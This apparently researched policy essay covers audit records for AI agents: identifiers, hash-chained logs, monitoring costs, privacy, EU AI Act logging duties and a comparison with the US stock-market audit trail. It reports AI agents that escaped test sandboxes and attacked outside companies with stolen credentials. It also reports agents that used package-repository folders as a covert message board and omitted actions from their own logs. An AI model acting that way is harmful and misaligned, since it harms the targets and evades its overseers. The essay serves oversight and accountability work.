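The first field of the event record should name the agent instance. The model's name is not enough, because many agents can run on the same model and an attacker may have hijacked only one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance its own identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance, such as `pricing-agent:p07`. In that proposal, an instance is roughly one chat session with one user.

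An instance's identifier would come with other information, such as safety documents, past incidents and links to any instances that it created or that created it. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent starts several sub-agents at different AI companies and has them make scam calls. The telephone company logs each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might also trace the callers' network addresses, so identifiers might only save time.

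An attacker could fake an agent's identifier by altering it on its way to the recipient, creating one in someone else's name, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent the first two. To prevent the third, the agent's operator has to tie the identifier to each of the agent's outputs. People can also easily avoid identifiers if they can run agents on their own computers and services still accept agents without identifiers.

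*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates an agent's identifier from the legal link between the agent and a person or company, and from a certificate about how the agent behaves. An investigator may need the legal link to find out who is responsible for the agent, but the link does not have to be public.

Common protocols still fall short of this. According to *AIP* (2026), an agent card in A2A gives an identity that the agent's operator has declared and nothing confirms. The paper also cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required callers to prove who they were. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities.

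A better technology, SPIFFE, checks a running program's properties, such as where it runs and which software image it uses, and then issues it a short-lived credential. The credential can prove that a particular program made a request, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it cannot show what the program will do next. If an agent obeys malicious instructions on a web page, its credential remains valid. Many copies of an agent may also share one credential, and then the record would not show which copy acted.

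The permission field is harder to verify once agents delegate to each other. Current systems can prove that a person authorised one agent, but in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove who had authorised an action after three or four handovers. The usual principle is that each handover may only reduce an agent's permissions. *AIP* proposes a chain of signed tokens to enforce this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes other designs that keep service passwords with an intermediary so the agent never holds them.

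Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, which asked how agents could log their actions verifiably and link them to human authorisation. It did not cover agents from untrusted outside sources. In November, the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments.

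### What a tamper-evident log proves

Identifiers show who created a record, but someone could change the record later. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if the data change at all. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be record *i*, *H* the function that calculates a hash, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. Each entry's hash is

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>i</sub>).

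If someone later changed the $95 in event 42 to $80, *h*<sub>42</sub> would no longer match, and neither would any hash after it. But whoever controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from that point on, so the operator has to deposit the latest hash with someone else from time to time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when the operator runs a log that can only be added to, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

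Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 events. A simple chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. Hashing events in batches of 100 made those changes detectable. Detecting two conflicting versions of the log also required posting the batch hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. Each event typically took 48 microseconds to record and used 512 bytes.

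Checking a large log also requires little data. *Right to History* (2026) reports that earlier researchers showed a log of 80 million events can be checked with a 3-kilobyte proof.

But an unaltered log may still be incomplete. In an example from Zhao, a company says a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway records four from the same account. The agent may have left one out, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the account.

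Zhao proves that the agent's log alone cannot confirm the company's claim that the agent sent no email without approval. The log would be the same whether the agent sent three approved emails and logged them all, or also sent a fourth without approval and did not log it. No method that reads only the log can distinguish these cases. Disproving the claim is easier, because one logged email with no matching approval is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

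The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its harness writes, such as the mail gateway's log. A sensor at the shared resource can provide one. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the logs of agent harnesses. A hash chain kept by the harness detected none of them, while a log kept outside it detected all 28.

*Mandato* (2026) describes a design that checks agents' actions against signed permissions. It claims that an auditor can verify the record's completeness without trusting the operator. This can hold only for actions that pass through the design's checkpoint, because the checkpoint can't record actions an agent takes by another route.

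### The cost of storing and reading a run

The TabPFN run produced about 13 million tokens, or about 50 megabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. Storing that text for a year at 3 cents per gigabyte a month would cost about 2 cents. The event records, two of 512 bytes each for every one of the 922 file exchanges, would add less than a megabyte.

A company that saves every request to the model will need more space than one that saves only the transcript, because each request repeats the earlier conversation. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript has 100,000 tokens but the requests contain about 5 million. Even if this made the TabPFN logs 50 times larger, a year's storage would cost about 90 cents.

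Reading the interactions costs much more than storing them. Prices vary widely between models, so the figures below assume $3 per million tokens. They also assume that the run contains 2,000 interactions and that a person takes ten minutes to check each alert, at $60 an hour.

| Task | Calculation | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Store the text for a year | 0.05 GB × $0.03 × 12 | $0.02 |
| Have a model read it once | 13 × $3 | $39 |
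| Check false alarms on 0.1% of interactions | 2 × $10 | $20 |
| Check false alarms on 1% of interactions | 20 × $10 | $200 |

The $39 is affordable for a large research run, at about 1% of the $3,000 that agents in the same project could spend on model calls. Five passes would cost $195. With a model at a tenth of the price, one pass would cost $3.90, but that model might miss more or raise more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags more than about 0.2% of interactions, people's time reviewing flags costs more than the model does. Because real incidents are so rare, reviewers would spend nearly all of that time on harmless events.

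Monitoring interactions is more expensive if the model has to compare transcripts. For 1,200 agents with a million tokens each, reading every transcript once would cost $3,600 at $3 per million tokens. Reading every pair together would take about 1.4 trillion tokens and cost $4.3 million. But if the agents' shared store had kept 70,000 event records of 200 tokens each, the model could read them all for $42, then open only the transcripts that looked relevant. Keeping event records may save far more on reading than the records cost.

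### Privacy and secrecy

Full records of agents' interactions can contain customers' addresses, staff conversations, confidential prices and passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that companies often leave access keys unprotected in logs, so an intruder who reads a monitor's records could use them to get into other systems.

Identifiers also create a privacy risk, even if the log contains no messages. Chan and colleagues compare them to the cookies that track people across websites, because a long-running agent's contacts could reveal a lot about its user. Otsuka and colleagues argue that investigation and privacy inherently conflict, because investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, while privacy requires keeping those events separate. They found no existing system that fully achieves both.

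One partial answer is redaction, in which software removes names, passwords or other sensitive details before saving a record. This works well for passwords, which investigators rarely need, but badly for the chair price, which they need to check whether the quote was right.

The log can instead hold a hash of the price, as *Mandato* does with sensitive values. If the supplier later shows the original price, an investigator can check that it matches. But a plain hash would not hide a price for long, because a computer could try all 100,000 possible prices up to $1,000 in whole cents almost instantly. Adding a secret random number to each price before hashing it prevents this.

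Encryption allows more selective access. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so a company can let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. But the events in each batch also share a higher-level key, and a court that obtained it could read the whole batch. Restricted access protects outsiders' secrets only if the company controls that key carefully and records who uses it.

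Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. This omission can make misbehavior harder to detect. Anthropic's offline monitor caught the break-in by its internal research model only when it could read that model's reasoning.

Deleting data early limits the damage from a leak, but it also limits what a company can discover later. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a rule to delete transcripts after 90 days would have erased the evidence. A company could keep the event records for a year or more and delete the full text after a few weeks, except where a monitor had raised an alert. That would preserve the record of links between agents with less risk to privacy. It would not help if the monitor missed an incident that nobody could understand without the text.

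## Who must keep and read the records

A company that runs agents can often decide when to delete their records, because few laws yet deal with them. It also holds only some of those records, because several businesses may contribute to one agent's work and each stores only what passes through its own systems.

### Five companies and one wrong price

Suppose company A again wants 50 chairs from company B. A harness maker built A's purchasing agent, and the agent's model runs on a model developer's computers. The agent looks up prices by calling a tool provider's MCP server, which copies many suppliers' price lists once an hour.

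The server copies B's price of $80 a chair at 9:30, and B raises the price to $95 at 10:00. At 10:05, the agent looks up the price, gets $80 and places an order. B charges $4,750, which is $750 more than A expected.

| Company | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model received a price of $80 and used it correctly | Whether $80 was the current price |
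| Harness maker | The tool call succeeded, if the product reports back at all | What the tool returned |
| Tool provider | The server returned a copy 35 minutes old, as its documentation allows | B's new price and A's order |
| Company A | The agent's whole transcript | The age of the price |
| Company B | The price rose at 10:00 and the order arrived a few minutes later | The agent's lookup, which never reached B |

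Every record is accurate, and every system worked as its maker intended. To find the cause, someone would need A's transcript, the tool provider's log and B's price history, but none of the five companies is responsible for combining them. If A, B and the tool provider each spent five hours on the problem at $60 an hour, the investigation would cost $900, more than the sum in dispute. They would probably split the disputed sum and leave the hourly copying unchanged.

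The same thing can happen with fewer parties. Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular knew that their exercises had an open internet connection. OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue on 27 June even though responders had identified the agents' message board.

The chain is shorter when one company plays several roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. By contrast, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with Breeze, and the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. According to the index, every developer has limited control over what happens between its agents and outside tools.

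### What developers disclose about their agents

The index covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 pieces of information about each. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025. They did not test the agents, so a missing entry means only that they found no public information. Some developers may keep good records without saying so, and products have changed since the index was compiled.

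Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions along with the model's visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed record of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. Twenty agents could connect to outside tools through MCP, twice as many as offered a detailed trace.

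Outside services may not know that a visitor is an agent. Seven of the 30 agents published stable network addresses and software names by which websites could recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that websites could check where they came from. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet agent did not identify itself. If such an agent visited B's website, B's server would log the visit accurately but might count it as a person's.

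Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting looks insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. The European Union has already written some.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the company that uses the system in its work.

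| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and providers and deployers must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces the rule for providers, and activeMind.legal reproduces the rule for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

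The Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act does not specify which data to record.

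None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for Annex I products will start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay to missing technical standards, without which companies could not be sure how to show compliance.

An EU rule about outputs took effect sooner. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the results as artificial in a form that software can read. The deadlines are 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones (Lewis Silkin, 2026). In December 2026, EU law does not yet require a log of what an AI system did.

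### A rejected job application

The Act would not cover the chair order even in 2028, because buying furniture is not a high-risk use. Suppose instead that company A's agent screens job applicants, which is a high-risk use. It asks company B's agent whether Anna Novak has an engineering degree. B's agent searches a university's database, finds the record of a different Anna Novak and answers no. A's agent rejects the application.

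Once the duties apply, A's system will have to log events that help to identify risks. B's answer is probably such an event, since it led to the rejection, but Article 12 does not mention messages between agents. B might argue that its agent performs only a narrow procedural task, which can take a system out of the high-risk category. If that argument is right, B would have no duty under these articles to log anything. The university only runs a database, so it would have no such duty either.

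Even if both companies kept logs, none of the three articles would require a shared identifier, synchronised clocks or a common format. A would have to keep only the logs under its own control, which do not include B's. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor its system and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. But A's agent would appear to be working normally, because A wants it to reject engineers without a degree.

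The retention period may also be too short. If Anna Novak complained after seven months, both companies might already have lawfully deleted their logs. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

The Act offers one way to connect the records. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If the company that built A's recruitment system had included B's service, it could use this agreement to require trace IDs from B. That would be harder if A had connected the two agents itself, or if A's agent had found B's on its own.

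Keeping a log also does not guarantee that anyone can use it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems, or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### The Commission's inquiries

The logging duties could not have helped European regulators with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the incidents happened before those duties apply and involved tests of general-purpose models. The Act has separate rules for such models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and the developers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyberattacks.

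The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters). By late August, it had sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes these requests as the first regulatory move under the Act.

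OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can by itself bring a fine.

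In early December, the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

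The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these tests. Article 2(8), which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to stay inside sandboxes, but the agents reached real companies.

A company could argue that real-world testing means only tests planned for the real world, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, rejects such a reading. He told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that leave a controlled environment.

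The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such incidents.

The exemption may also apply to only some of the agents, since it covers only what happens before release. A few of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market in July, it would have a weaker case for exempting it than for exempting its internal research model.

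A broad reading of the Act would give the Commission power to ask how developers contain and monitor their tests. That reading would not by itself require anyone to keep transcripts for a set time, or to match them with the records of a company the agents had attacked.

### A record of every US stock order

The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for US shares and options, is an example of a record-keeping regime designed for interactions. Investors' orders often pass through several brokers and exchanges, and regulators used to struggle to trace them.

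On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers to find out what had happened, and took almost five months to publish their main account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the markets, had probably begun work on the audit trail before the crash showed why it was needed, and proposed it 20 days after the crash.

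Regulators already had several audit trails, but some covered only particular markets, and combining them was slow and error-prone, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Two sources often shared no "key fields", such as an order number, so nobody could match their records reliably. A2A logs from two companies have the same problem if neither company stores the other's identifiers.

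The audit trail solves it by linking identifiers. Suppose broker X receives an order and numbers it X17. It passes the order to broker Y under the number Y52, and Y sends it to an exchange under the number Z88. Each firm reports its step, including the number it received and the number it passed on. A central database joins X17 to Y52 and Y52 to Z88, then gives the whole chain a single number.

Unlike a trace ID, this final number does not have to accompany the order. The sender and the receiver both report each handover, so if one firm leaves it out, the other's report can reveal the omission, which a single agent's log cannot do.

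Records also need accurate times, because many orders can arrive in the same second. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, check them before and during each trading day, and retain the results for at least three years. Clocks used only for manual orders would have to be within one second.

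### Fourteen years, rising costs and a privacy dispute

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

The SEC had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from higher traffic. The plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. If those figures are comparable, the 2025 budget works out at about $1.60 per million events, less than half the $3.80 implied by the original estimates. The designers' main error was therefore underestimating how much data firms would send, and the volume from agents would be even harder to predict. These figures leave out what brokers spend on preparing their reports.

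The exchanges have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that a federal appeals court struck down the funding model in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. A temporary replacement divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or other self-regulatory body and the brokers on the two sides.

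The privacy dispute was about who should know which investor placed an order. The original plan required social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. Brokers objected to putting so much personal data in one place, and investors sued over the SEC's authority to require the system. In 2020, the SEC waived the requirement for social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025, it did the same for most Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026, it let the exchanges delete the customer details already collected.

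Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across brokers because each customer has a code, but they have to look outside the database to find out who the customer is. The SEC gave up the most sensitive information and kept most of what it needed to link orders. An agent's identifier could work the same way, with the operator holding the user's name until an investigator had grounds to ask for it.

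The system may soon change again. In August 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, planned to rescind the 2012 rule, according to *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026). In November, the SEC proposed to take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress. SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, had asked for much the same in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, complaining of privacy risks and large cost overruns. Firms would still report substantially the same data, so the proposal would mainly change who runs and funds the system.

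### Where the comparison with markets fails

Stock markets have registered members, so regulators know which firms should report, and a broker that refuses can lose its place in the market. But anyone can run an agent on a downloaded model without registering, so regulators have no list of who should report and no membership to revoke. The agents that most need watching may also belong to people who would never report.

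Market messages also come in a few fixed types, for placing, passing on, changing, cancelling or completing an order. Even so, the SEC has had to reconsider how to treat spoken exchanges on trading floors and some electronic requests for quotes. Agents mostly exchange free text, and one message may contain a question, an instruction and a customer's address. A rule would have to specify which of these was a reportable event.

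Agents can create new routes for their messages, whereas a trading order usually reaches an exchange by an established route. OpenAI's agents used folder names in a package repository as a message board. No list of message types written in 2025 would have included folder names, so OpenAI could have followed a rule based on such a list and still had no report of the message board.

Finally, the SEC and the exchanges employ people to search the audit trail for manipulation across the whole market, and they have legal powers to act on what they find. If every company reported its agents' interactions to a central database, no existing body would have the staff to read them.

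The comparison with the audit trail holds better for agents' transactions over standard protocols. An A2A task already has an ID and a fixed set of states, and both companies know they are taking part. The audit trail's rule that both sides record each handover would be easiest to copy for payments and orders between agents.

### For and against a legal duty

Supporters of a mandate can point out that joint records mostly benefit someone other than the company that pays for them. If B stored a span for every request from A, the main use of those spans might be to prove that B had quoted the wrong price. A large customer could demand the records in a contract, but a small one probably could not, and Anna Novak has no contract with B.

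Hugging Face also had no agreement with OpenAI about tracing attacks by OpenAI's agents. The best reason for a legal duty is that a contract can't help people who didn't know they would need one.

The stock market's experience partly supports this. The securities industry's regulatory body, now called FINRA, combined its records with those of other exchanges before any rule required a full audit trail, so joint records were possible without a mandate. But these records covered only the exchanges FINRA had agreements with, and regulators still lacked a complete picture of the market.

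Opponents can reply that a mandate would come too early. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents are still unstable. A law that fixed today's format could force companies to keep using it long after better ones appeared. If the law left the format open, companies might not know how to comply, a problem that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

A mandate could also lead companies to keep sensitive data they would otherwise delete. The audit trail's operators spent years removing data that the original plan required them to collect, and personal information is harder to remove from agents' messages than from stock orders.

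Both concerns apply most strongly to a central database of full messages. A narrower law could require companies to keep four facts about each transaction between their agents: the identifier the other side sent, the time, the type of action and the version of any shared data. Each company would store its own records and hand over the matching ones after a serious incident or a formal complaint. The law could leave the file format to standards bodies.

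Such a duty would have settled the chair dispute if it had also covered the tool provider, whose record would have shown the outdated version of the price list. It would also have led Anna Novak to the university record that B's agent had wrongly matched to her. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents using stolen credentials do not send their real identifier. To prevent that attack, OpenAI would have needed to read its own transcripts in time, and a rule about how long to keep them would not have ensured that anyone did.
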